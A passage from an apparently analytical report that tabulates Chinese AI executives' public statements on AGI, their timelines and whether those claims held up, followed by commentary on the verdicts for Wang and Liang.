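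| Yang | February 2024, readers of Tencent News | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do | None | Ten years | Heavy advertising, then a focus on models and agents | Not yet testable |
| Yang | End of 2025, staff | Focus on agents, not on user numbers | None | 2026 | K3 and K3.1 Pro promoted for agent work | Kept so far |
| Zhang | September 2025, press | AI may surpass people in some respects and fall far short in many | None | 2030 | None needed | Not yet testable |
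| Tang | July 2026, staff and partners | AGI research before short-term revenue | None | Several years | Full-year accounts still to come | Not yet testable |
| Lee | October 2024, press | Money and chips will not stop the leading start-ups | Talent and determination | One year, as read here | Gave up the largest models in January 2025 | Mistaken forecast |
| Wang | April 2023, press | Build a Chinese OpenAI | None | Open | Turned to medicine in 2025 | Broken |

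The verdict on Wang is the most debatable. R1, which was beyond his control, had made it much harder for a small company to sell a general model. But every start-up faced the same change, Moonshot and Zhipu carried on, and Wang blamed a lack of focus. The verdict is that he gave up the plan, and he may well have been right to do so.

Liang's favourable scores cover only about six months, during which he had more money than he could easily spend. They would be stronger evidence if he kept making the same choices after DeepSeek went public and its shareholders could see what each one cost.
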